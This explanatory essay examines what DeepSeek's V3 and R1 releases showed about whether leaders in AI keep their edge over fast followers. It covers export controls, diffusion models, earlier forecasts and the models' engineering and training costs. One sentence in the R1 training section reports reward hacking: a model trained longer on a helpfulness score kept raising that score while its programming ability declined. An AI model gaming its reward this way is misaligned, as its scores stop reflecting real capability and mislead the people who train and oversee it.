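# What DeepSeek's 2025 releases showed about American leads and fast followers in AI

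## The two accounts of AI competition and the releases that tested them

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI lab that the hedge fund High-Flyer founded in 2023. In the winter of 2024–25 it released two large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write and code) that came close to the best American systems and cost far less to use. The releases were relevant to several questions about AI competition that strategists already disagreed on: whether the front-runner can keep its lead, whether American limits on chip sales to China protect that lead, how easily rivals can copy a leading model, and whether racing is worthwhile.

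The first model, V3, came out on 26 December 2024. DeepSeek (2024) said when announcing it that the gap between open and closed models was narrowing, and put the cost of the final training run, excluding earlier research, at $5.576 million. R1 followed on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. DeepSeek (2025) described it as "on par with OpenAI-o1", the model that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had first shown the previous September. By 27 January DeepSeek's phone app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American store, and on that day Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost more than $600 billion in market value. In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the Washington think tank CSIS recounts the week and judges that the falling costs continued an old trend, and that the surprise was that a Chinese laboratory had delivered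 them.

### Terms of the dispute

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimate it with the standard method of multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text, then by six. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a given amount of compute yields. It rises every year as researchers find better designs and training methods.

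An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. DeepSeek published the weights of both V3 and R1, while OpenAI sold access to o1 but did not publish its weights.

A reasoning model works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers produce this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. The technical paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that an experimental version, rewarded only for correct answers and proper formatting, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on an American mathematics competition during training.

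Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The policy analyst Dean Ball explains in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't* (2025) that the smaller model learns more this way than it would from the original data. DeepSeek distilled six smaller models from its own R1, but a company can also distil a competitor's model without permission.

Since October 2022, American export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The first version blocked chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded by making chips for China with slower connections, and the US government banned those chips in October 2023.

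### The lead-based account

On the lead-based account, the front-runner in AI can hold a lasting and strategically useful advantage, chiefly through computing power and secrecy. Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, made the clearest case for the role of computing power in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), published a few days after R1 appeared. He starts from the observation that results improve smoothly with more training. For example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

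Suppose a laboratory then discovers a way to double efficiency. The 40% model now costs $5 million, which a poorer follower can afford. But a more capable model is worth so much that a laboratory with $100 million has little reason to spend less, so it spends the same amount and gets a better model. Cheaper training therefore improves everyone's models, and the developer with the most chips stays ahead. Amodei expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to require millions of chips, far more than DeepSeek was reported to own.

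The other half of the advantage is the algorithms that the leader keeps secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that Western laboratories' unpublished algorithms might within a few years be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he also thought the laboratories' security was so weak that China could steal those algorithms, and that China might build power plants and data centres faster than the United States. In this version of the account, keeping the lead depends on defending it.

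The last step in the argument is that AI systems that can do AI research would speed up the development of their successors, so the first developer to have them might pull away from the rest. Aschenbrenner compares the effect of such a lead to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a technological lead of twenty to thirty years let an American-led coalition destroy the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. If AI compresses decades of military research into a few years, a lead of a year or two could have a similar effect, and in a very fast transition a lead of months might be enough. A longer lead would also leave more time for safety, since a country two years ahead could pause for six months to make sure that it controls its systems and still be ahead, which a country with a two-month lead could not do.

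Amodei was more guarded and wrote only that a temporary lead could become durable. By early 2025, years of measurements supported the argument from scale, but compounding was still a forecast, and most of the strategic value in the lead-based account depends on compounding.

### The fast-follower account

The fast-follower account holds that rivals soon reproduce each advance at lower cost, so leads are short however hard the leader works. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, took this position in a July 2024 interview, which the newsletter ChinaTalk later translated. *What does the man behind DeepSeek want* (Sun, 2025) quotes him as saying that "any moat created by closed source AI will be short-lived." Ball's reason was that the method behind o1 appears to have been fairly simple, and a strong team elsewhere could find it independently, since governments can restrict chips but not discovery.

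In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri lists the ways AI capability spreads. Developers openly released 65.7% of the large general-purpose models of 2023, up from 44.4% in 2022. Processing a million tokens cost $20 in late 2022 and seven cents about two years later, a 280-fold drop. Researchers often change employers and take their know-how with them, and 47% of the top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate studies in China. Abiri adds that export controls push Chinese companies to use scarce chips better and to develop their own.

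CSIS describes DeepSeek's technical team as educated and trained almost entirely in China, so returning emigrants can explain little of its success. Published methods are a more likely explanation. The fall in prices is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows how quickly existing capabilities become cheap, and Amodei already allows for that in his argument.

Abiri concludes that if an advantage disappears within months, governments gain little by giving up safety regulation to obtain it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* instead defines the prize as the wide and effective adoption of AI by industries. The table shows what the strong form of each account implies for the four disputed questions.

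| Question | Lead-based account | Fast-follower account |
|---|---|---|
| How durable is a lead? | It lasts while the leader has more compute and guards its methods, and it may widen once AI speeds up AI research. | Rivals reach each new level within months, even with far smaller budgets. |
| What do chip controls achieve? | They cannot prevent a single good model, but they can deny China the millions of chips that the most advanced systems will need. | They buy some time at best, and they encourage efficient methods and a domestic chip industry. |
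| How easy is imitation? | Easy for older capabilities and for methods still cheap to apply; hard at the frontier if laboratories keep their secrets. | Easy in general, through publications, open weights, distillation and hiring. |
| Is racing worthwhile? | Yes, because even a short lead could bring military superiority or time for safety work. | Rarely, because the advantage fades while the risks of haste remain. |

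### Where both accounts can be right

Few of the people involved hold every view in either account. Ball thought that nobody could monopolise the discovery of reasoning methods, but he still defended chip controls, arguing that a country needs chips to serve a model to millions of users. Michael Horowitz, one of the experts whose reactions appear in Froman's *DeepSeek* (2025) for the Council on Foreign Relations, saw limited first-mover advantages in current models but credited export controls with buying time. In a leaked talk to investors that OODA Loop summarised in July 2026, Liang called access to compute the main gap between China and the United States.

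Statistics on model development are also consistent with both accounts. Mertens and colleagues compared 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on one broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold between the top model at the start of the period and the top model at the end. Over the same period, the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, rather low score fell by a factor of 50. The pattern was similar on a mathematics test, where compute accounted for about three quarters of frontier performance. The data stop soon after R1, but the results are what one would expect if leaders stayed ahead through scale while followers matched older results through efficiency.

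A small model by the economist Li Gan shows how a follower can copy quickly and still never arrive. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower's speed has two parts: its own research, *a*, and diffusion from the leader, which closes a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap each month. If the leader advances at a steady speed *ν*, the gap settles at

*G\** = (*ν* − *a*) / *δ*.

In an illustrative example with round numbers, the leader advances 1 unit a month, the follower's own research adds 0.4 units a month, and diffusion closes 10% of the gap each month. The gap settles at 6 units, so the follower stays six months behind indefinitely. If copying becomes twice as effective, the lag falls to three months. The steady gap disappears only if the follower's own research matches or outpaces the leader's. If the leader stops, the follower needs about nine months to catch up at the original copying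 rate, because there is less to copy as the gap narrows.

Gan calibrates the model with a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, which implies that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Both inputs are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 81% is not a measurement of China. The model is still useful for interpreting the DeepSeek episode. A quick reproduction of o1 is evidence that diffusion is fast, but it is much weaker evidence about whether DeepSeek could set the pace alone. Judging that requires looking at what was new in its work. CSIS found that some of the techniques were original and that American companies had already discovered others without publishing them.

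Secrecy would lower *δ*. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets approach the frontier through shared technical progress, and notes that proprietary methods could slow them substantially. They would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress remained shared. A defender of the lead-based account can accept this and reply that they may catch up too late.

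That reply depends on the stakes, which are separate from the length of the lead. Someone who expects compounding soon may think even a four-month lead is worth racing for, while someone who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy may think a two-year lead is hardly worth the effort. The two governments may also have different goals. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers do not aim at artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work).

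### Lag, capability and cost

"Close behind" can refer to time, capability or cost, and much of the argument after January 2025 did not distinguish them. A lag is the number of months between when the leader reaches some level of capability and when the follower does, and it depends on where the count begins. Amodei placed V3 close to American models 7–10 months older, counting from when the models were trained. R1 came four months after OpenAI first showed o1, but only about five weeks after the December version of o1 that DeepSeek chose for comparison. By then OpenAI had also announced a stronger successor, o3, but had not released it, and lags measured between public releases leave out such models.

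A capability gap is a difference in performance on one date. Futurism cites a Stanford report that put the top American model 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rival in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking of AI systems. Converting that figure into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. In Gan's scenario of accelerating progress, the leader takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering for AI to surpassing human scientists in every field. About half of that progress comes in the last three months and, by Gan's equations, about 4% in the first three. A follower that stayed three months behind would therefore seem almost level at the beginning and far behind at the end.

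A follower can also charge less than the leader. When R1 was released, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1, while DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1, about one twenty-seventh as much. The lower prices don't necessarily mean that DeepSeek had lower costs. For a business choosing a model, the price difference may outweigh a few points on a test, but it has little bearing on Aschenbrenner's argument, which concerns the first developer to build a system capable of AI research, at almost any price.

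## Forecasts on record before January 2025

Both accounts had appeared in speeches, essays, journal articles and a leaked memo well before R1's release. Most of the writers were arguing for a policy, so separating what they expected from what they wanted takes some care. Few gave a date or a number. Some were writing about chips or fighter jets, and their arguments apply to language models only by extension.

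### Officials, laboratory leaders and AI-safety strategists

In September 2022, a few weeks before the first chip controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, stated the official version of the lead-based account. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), he told a technology conference that American export policy had followed a "sliding scale", under which the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He considered that approach out of date and said that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

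The sentence refers to foundational technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips". Sullivan mentioned AI elsewhere in the speech, next to microelectronics and quantum computing, but he did not discuss a lead in AI models. He gave no size or date for the chip lead. A statement of aims like this cannot turn out false, but behind it is a prediction that export controls work. His evidence was Russia, where he said sanctions had forced the military to use chips from dishwashers. Russia is not a close comparison for China. Sullivan himself described the main competitor as willing to devote "nearly limitless resources" to overtaking the United States, and China had a large chip industry of its own.

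In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Aschenbrenner rated the best Chinese models as equal at most to those of second-tier American laboratories. One example was Yi-Large, which seemed to reach GPT-4's class on a public ranking more than a year after GPT-4's release. He also thought that Chinese developers relied heavily on American open models. Another Yi model had essentially the architecture of Meta's Llama 2, with a few lines of code changed. As far as he could see, China had driven none of the key breakthroughs of recent years.

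He did not expect this to last. He predicted that unless the American laboratories tightened their security very soon, they would leak the key breakthroughs for artificial general intelligence within 12 to 24 months, or by the middle of 2026 at the latest. China could then match American capabilities. He also warned against relying on the chip controls. Chinese factories could apparently make chips with 7-nanometre technology, the generation Nvidia had used for its A100, and he estimated that equivalent performance cost China only two to three times as much. He expected the serious Chinese effort to begin once the Communist Party understood what was at stake. He compared China to Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was a strong competitor a year and a half later.

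Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would seek a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", and use it to gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of powerful AI to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Eventually its adversaries would be better off accepting the same bargain than competing.

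He called this his current guess and did not say how long the temporary advantage had to last. In his version, a short lead becomes a long one largely through diplomacy, and he expected less from compounding than Aschenbrenner did. He wrote in a footnote that powerful AI would probably help build still more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would limit what AI could achieve.

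Others who worried about the dangers of AI rejected the race altogether. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the coalition strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that portraying AI as a national contest helps create the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner describes. Neither objection depends on how far behind China was, so a new measurement of the gap could not settle the dispute.

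Opinions about Chinese developers also varied. By mid-2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was predicting that Chinese models would be as much of a force as Chinese drones and electric cars. He also thought that DeepSeek had hired "unfathomable geniuses", according to ChinaTalk's translation of the introduction to Liang's interview.

### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Pilz, Heim and Brown, who study how computing power can be used to regulate AI, explained how a lead and rapid copying can coexist. The paper starts from the falling cost of training. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Hardware gave about twice as much computation per dollar every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed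 for this task every nine months. Together, these rates would cut the cost about 160-fold over four years, close to the actual drop of at least 200-fold.

Their model has two steps. Hardware converts an investment *i* into a number of operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms convert those operations into performance *p*, so that

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Both functions improve over time. The access effect is that the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more developers can afford it. Performance for a given investment also rises, and this performance effect benefits every developer, including the one that spends the most.

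In a hypothetical example, a large laboratory, a medium-sized company and a lone researcher each have a constant budget, and some capability appears above a certain level of performance. At first none of them can reach that level. The laboratory reaches it after one round of improvements, the company after a second, and the researcher after a third. By then the laboratory and the company have moved on to higher levels, so the laboratory, as the largest investor, keeps discovering new capabilities while old ones spread.

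If, for example, the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every year and the follower has one eighth of the leader's budget, the follower needs three halvings, or three years, to reach the leader's present level. If the cost halves every six months, the lag shrinks to eighteen months. In both cases, the leader is still training with eight times as much computing power on any given day. Faster gains in efficiency shorten the lag without reducing the difference in resources, so a cheap model that matches last year's best does not show that the leader has lost its advantage. Amodei made much the same argument after R1, fourteen months after Pilz and colleagues published theirs.

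The simple version assumes that budgets are constant, that all developers have equal access to every improvement, and that they can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax each assumption. Leaders had been raising their budgets much faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leaders had also become secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4. Both changes widen the gap, while the performance effect alone does not necessarily widen it.

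Other mechanisms narrow the gap. A laboratory may publish its model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2, or spies may steal them. Performance on some tasks also reaches a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further spending improves the leader's results very little and everyone else catches up. The value of a small lead also varies. In automated trading, where one firm gains at another's expense, even a slight advantage may bring large rewards.

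The forecast is hard to refute because almost any close follower fits one of its many exceptions. But an investigator can check each exception separately. For example, if two models score alike because both are near the test's maximum score, a harder test should separate them again.

### Scholars of international relations and of China

Political scientists were arguing about imitation before large language models became a strategic concern. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argued that copying advanced weapons no longer saves time or money. This contradicts a common assumption in their field, the "advantage of backwardness", that rising states can borrow the leader's research and close the gap quickly. Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but China was struggling to bring its fighter jets up to the American standard.

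Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued that military technology had become harder to copy because its complexity had risen exponentially. Their article for War on the Rocks gave the example of a modern fighter, whose software runs to millions of lines. Even at a fairly low error rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines, each million lines contains 5,900 defects, and an imitator has no shortcut for finding and fixing them. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Gady (2019) summarized their forecast that China would not be able to steal its way to the top in military technology. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) continued the debate that autumn with *Correspondence*, in the same journal.

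Whether the argument carries over to AI depends on how much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that engineers learn it through practice and cannot simply write it down. Aschenbrenner considered this objection in a note and rejected it. He divided the knowledge into two layers. The first, the engineering skill needed for very large training runs, is partly tacit, but Chinese teams had already shown that they could train large models. The second is the recipe, such as the model's architecture and the formulas for scaling it up, which someone could explain in a one-hour call. Liang took a middle position, saying that technology has no secrets but that "replication requires time and cost". He gave Nvidia as an example of a company that remained well protected for that reason.

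The political scientist Jeffrey Ding focuses on how countries use AI. By July 2019, he thought people exaggerated China's strength in the field, according to *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019). Ding's *China's AI Implementation Gap* distinguishes a country's capacity to innovate from its capacity to spread innovations through the economy. He considers the second especially important for a technology with as many uses as AI, and he finds China weak in it, partly because Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt earlier information technologies. A Chinese model at the frontier would not contradict this argument.

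Ding also co-wrote the most specific forecast by China specialists. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) judged that China was "years, not months" behind in large language models. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's models trailed the best American ones by at least two or three years.

Toner and colleagues supported this with examples. A Beijing institute's WuDao 2.0 had impressed journalists in 2021 because it had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. The search company Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with prerecorded demonstrations, and users later found that it made mistakes in basic mathematics and translation. Toner and colleagues counted 17 Chinese models trained on Nvidia chips and only three trained on Chinese ones. Censorship was another burden because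 developers cannot precisely control what a language model writes. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models are not even allowed to count to ten, since eight and nine recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

These cases are better evidence about the laggards of 2021–23 than about what a strong new team might do, and Toner and colleagues allowed that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner". Their estimate of the lag is easy to check against later models. They also compared Chinese laboratories to a slower cyclist in the leaders' slipstream, who would probably slow down if innovation elsewhere slackened. That claim is harder to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had moved more slowly. The secrecy that Pilz and colleagues described offered a partial test, because a Chinese laboratory that kept pace after the Americans had stopped publishing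 would need something besides their papers. That could be its own research, but it could also be leaks, former employees or the outputs of American models.

### Open-model advocates and DeepSeek

The boldest fast-follower forecast came from Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google. In early April 2023, he posted a memo titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI" on the company's internal servers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and OpenAI struggling to keep up with open-source AI* (2023). Employees shared it thousands of times, Fortune (2023) reported. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*.

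Sernau feared competition from the open-source community. Someone had leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA models in March 2023, and within weeks academics and hobbyists were making improved versions for a few hundred dollars or less. Many used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of corrections to a model instead of adjusting all its parameters. Corrections from different people can be combined, so improvements accumulate. Sernau inferred that small models with fast updates would overtake giant models that companies had to retrain from scratch. He wrote that open alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless it changed its stance.

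His evidence was thin for such a large claim. One of the best results came from Koala, which cost $100 to train. In more than half of comparisons, people either preferred its answers to ChatGPT's or had no preference. That kind of test can miss differences on harder tasks. The cheap models also depended on expensive ones. Many were built on LLaMA, and Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Patel and Ahmad wrote that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with the memo.

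Sernau predicted that open models would win because people could adjust small models cheaply. His prediction should be judged separately from his reasoning, because DeepSeek trained V3 from scratch, which he had called "the hard path".

Liang shared much of the conclusion but thought little of following as a strategy. In the full text of his July 2024 interview, he called closed-source moats temporary specifically "in the face of disruptive technologies", and added that OpenAI's closed approach could not stop others from catching up. People often said that Chinese AI was one or two years behind, he told his interviewer, but the real gap was between originality and imitation. He said China would always be a follower unless that changed.

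Most Chinese companies at the time were copying Llama's architecture and concentrating on applications. A DeepSeek team had spent months developing a new attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates the words in a text to one another. The new mechanism needed 5–13% as much memory as the usual design.

Liang estimated that even the best Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much computing power as the international leaders to get the same result. They needed twice as much because their model structures and training were less efficient, and twice as much again because they got less out of the data. He said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the bans on shipments of advanced chips were. Liang, whose company became the standard example of a fast follower, therefore agreed with the lead-based account about chips and considered following a dead end.

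### How specific the forecasts were

Three of these sources give or imply a figure for the Chinese lag. The researchers who spoke to Toner and colleagues put it at at least two or three years in mid-2023, Aschenbrenner's example implies a little over one year in June 2024, and Liang repeated the common estimate of one or two years in July 2024. The lag may have been shrinking, or the sources may have been counting from different starting points. None of the figures rests on systematic measurement. The table lists evidence that would count against each forecast.

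| Forecast | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Gilli and Gilli, 2019 | China quickly and cheaply matches the most advanced American weapons by copying them. |
| Sullivan, September 2022 | China's supply of advanced chips grows as fast under the controls as it would have without them. |
| Sernau's memo in Patel and Ahmad, spring 2023 | Closed models stay ahead and keep their paying users, or the best open models turn out to be giants trained from scratch. |
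| Toner and colleagues, June 2023 | A Chinese model comes within months of the best American one, or Chinese laboratories make advances that others adopt. |
| Pilz and colleagues, November 2023 | A developer with far less compute reaches a new capability first, without relying on another developer's model. |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | China stays well behind although American laboratories remain insecure, or it catches up mainly through its own research. |
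| Liang, July 2024 | Closed laboratories keep their methods out of reach for years, or laboratories short of chips keep pace indefinitely. |
| Amodei, October 2024 | China draws level even though a coalition restricts its chips effectively. |

Some later writers described more American complacency than these forecasts show. After leaving office, Sullivan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that American policy had for decades treated China as a copycat and the American lead as durable. In *American Affairs*, Gregory and Hammond complained that too many American observers had believed China incapable of finding breakthroughs on its own. None of the forecasters above went that far about AI. Toner and colleagues came closest, but they left room for change. Complacency may well have been common among officials and investors.

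### Following as a reason to slow down and a reason to race

People who wanted to develop AI quickly pointed mainly to China. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate in May 2023 that one danger of regulation was that China or someone else might progress faster. The same month, Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, called the American position "relatively precarious". Both had a commercial interest in the matter. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Scale AI and the defence contractor Palantir pressed for a larger military AI budget to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

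Toner and colleagues wrote their article to answer this argument. They reasoned that Washington could safely regulate if China was years behind and still relied on American research. Chinese developers also faced stricter rules than any under discussion in the United States, including a draft rule that would have required them to verify the truth and accuracy of their training data. Toner and colleagues also recalled the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when inflated estimates of Soviet strength shaped American policy.

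Aschenbrenner also thought that Chinese models were mediocre and derivative, but he drew the opposite lesson, that the United States had to protect and extend its lead before it could safely slow down. Pilz and colleagues treated a lead as advance warning. They argued that because the largest developers encounter dangerous capabilities first, governments should require them to test for these capabilities and share what they find, and should prepare defences before the capabilities spread.

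Much of the disagreement is about what a follower does when the leader slows. In Gan's model, that depends on the follower's own research. A follower that closes 10% of the gap each month and does its own research at a tenth of the leader's speed settles nine months behind. If the leader halves its speed, the lag falls only to eight months, because the follower has less to copy and slows down too. In the earlier example, where the follower's own research runs at 40% of the leader's original speed, the same slowdown cuts the lag from six months to two.

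The case for regulation therefore relied at least as much on the claim about dependence as on the estimate of two or three years. A year after Toner and colleagues made that claim, Liang told his interviewer that China should become "a contributor instead of freeriding".

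## DeepSeek's technical reports and the true cost of its models

How much DeepSeek was already contributing, rather than freeriding, depends partly on what was new in V3 and R1. The company's detailed reports on both models also contain the figures behind the argument about cost. V3 was cheap to train mainly because it did little arithmetic per token, did much of it at lower numerical precision, and lost little time to data transfer between chips.

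### How V3 saved compute

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In a conventional, or "dense", model, every parameter is used to process every token. V3 is a mixture of experts, in which most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that all but the first three of V3's 61 layers each have 256 specialised experts and one shared expert that handles every token. A router scores the specialised experts for each token and picks the eight with the highest scores. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion (5.5%) for each token, and its training compute depends on the smaller number.

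This design wastes chips if the router keeps choosing the same few experts, because the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small bonus that the router adds to that expert's score. After each training step, the software lowers the bonus by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raises it by the same amount for underused ones. The bonus affects which experts the router chooses, but not how much weight their outputs receive.

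Compressing the attention memory saves money mostly when people use the model, rather than during training. To write the next token, a model uses information about all the earlier ones, which it keeps in the key-value cache. The cache grows with the length of the text and fills up the chip's memory. V3 compresses the entry for each token to 576 numbers per layer. A textbook attention layer of the same dimensions would store 32,768, or 57 times as many. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports a smaller reduction, of up to 93.3%. The compression does more to explain R1's low price than V3's low training cost.

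V3 also does most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the then-usual 16-bit ones. This doubles the theoretical speed and saves memory. But an 8-bit number can take at most 256 values, so when a large set of numbers shares one scale, a single very large number can make the small ones lose detail. DeepSeek's engineers therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, for example 128 intermediate results at a time.

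DeepSeek's engineers found that Nvidia's H800 chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products of 8-bit numbers. In a test with 4,096 products per sum, the error reached nearly 2%. To reduce it, their software moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. Sensitive components, such as the router and the attention calculation, stayed at higher precision. In trial runs with two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

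DeepSeek needed a different remedy for the slow links of the H800, Nvidia's version of its H100 for the Chinese market. The H800 has the same computing power as the H100 but slower connections. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s in servers of eight. Links inside a server carried 160 gigabytes a second, and links between servers carried 50. A mixture-of-experts model like V3 uses these links heavily because it constantly sends tokens to experts on other servers. With ordinary scheduling, V3 would have spent about as much time on communication as on computation.

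DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network once to reach a server, and the faster internal links then pass it to the right chip. A schedule called DualPipe also lets each chip compute on one batch of data while another is in transit, which hides almost all of the delay. This leaves less computing power for the model, because 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip only manage communication. The engineers asked chipmakers to build separate hardware for that task.

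DeepSeek had already used its versions of the mixture of experts and the compressed cache in its previous model, V2, and other researchers had experimented with 8-bit training. DeepSeek claimed that the balancing method and the use of 8-bit training at this scale were new. Amodei, a competitor, called V3 "the real innovation" and singled out its management of the cache and its unusually extensive use of the mixture of experts. He thought R1 was much less interesting as engineering.

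### How R1-Zero and R1 learned to reason

R1-Zero is the experimental version that learned without human examples of reasoning. DeepSeek started from the V3 base model and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic, with a short instruction to reason first and then give its answer in a marked place. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and a program compared the final answers with the known solution or ran the code against test cases. An attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and another for following the format, but none for the quality of its reasoning.

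The training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If attempt *i* receives the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, the rest earn 0, and formatting doesn't affect the reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the question, so questions must not be too easy or too hard. The usual alternative, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to predict how well the model will do. Using the group average instead removes the need for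 that network.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model began to write longer answers and check its own work, although nobody had shown it how. Words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became frequent after step 8,000. Accuracy on the hardest of five levels in a standard set of mathematics problems rose from about 55% to 90%.

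R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and trained it in four stages:

1. The model imitated a few thousand readable examples of reasoning.
2. It practised on checkable questions, as R1-Zero had, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly reduced its performance.
3. DeepSeek collected the best answers from the resulting model, added examples of other tasks such as writing, and trained on about 800,000 examples in total.
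4. A final round of reinforcement learning combined checkable questions with general requests, for which other models estimated how helpful and harmless the answers were.

DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety scores only in the last 400 of the final training round's 1,700 steps. In an experiment with longer training on a helpfulness score, the model learned to keep raising its score while getting worse at competitive programming. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods, explains that softer rewards of this kind are feasible only once the model's reasoning is solid.

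Amodei considered R1 essentially a replication of o1. He said reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 produced huge gains, so for a while any company with a strong base model could afford to compete. A LessWrong commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* objected that he had not discussed R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning test considered more important than R1. The commenter wondered whether the large laboratories had already known that the method would work without human examples. Outsiders could not tell because OpenAI had not published how it trained o1, but the recipe was public after January 2025.

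### What the $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek calculated the cost of V3 by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It gave no cost for R1 until September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper. The table combines the two sets of figures.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
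| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$0.294 million** |

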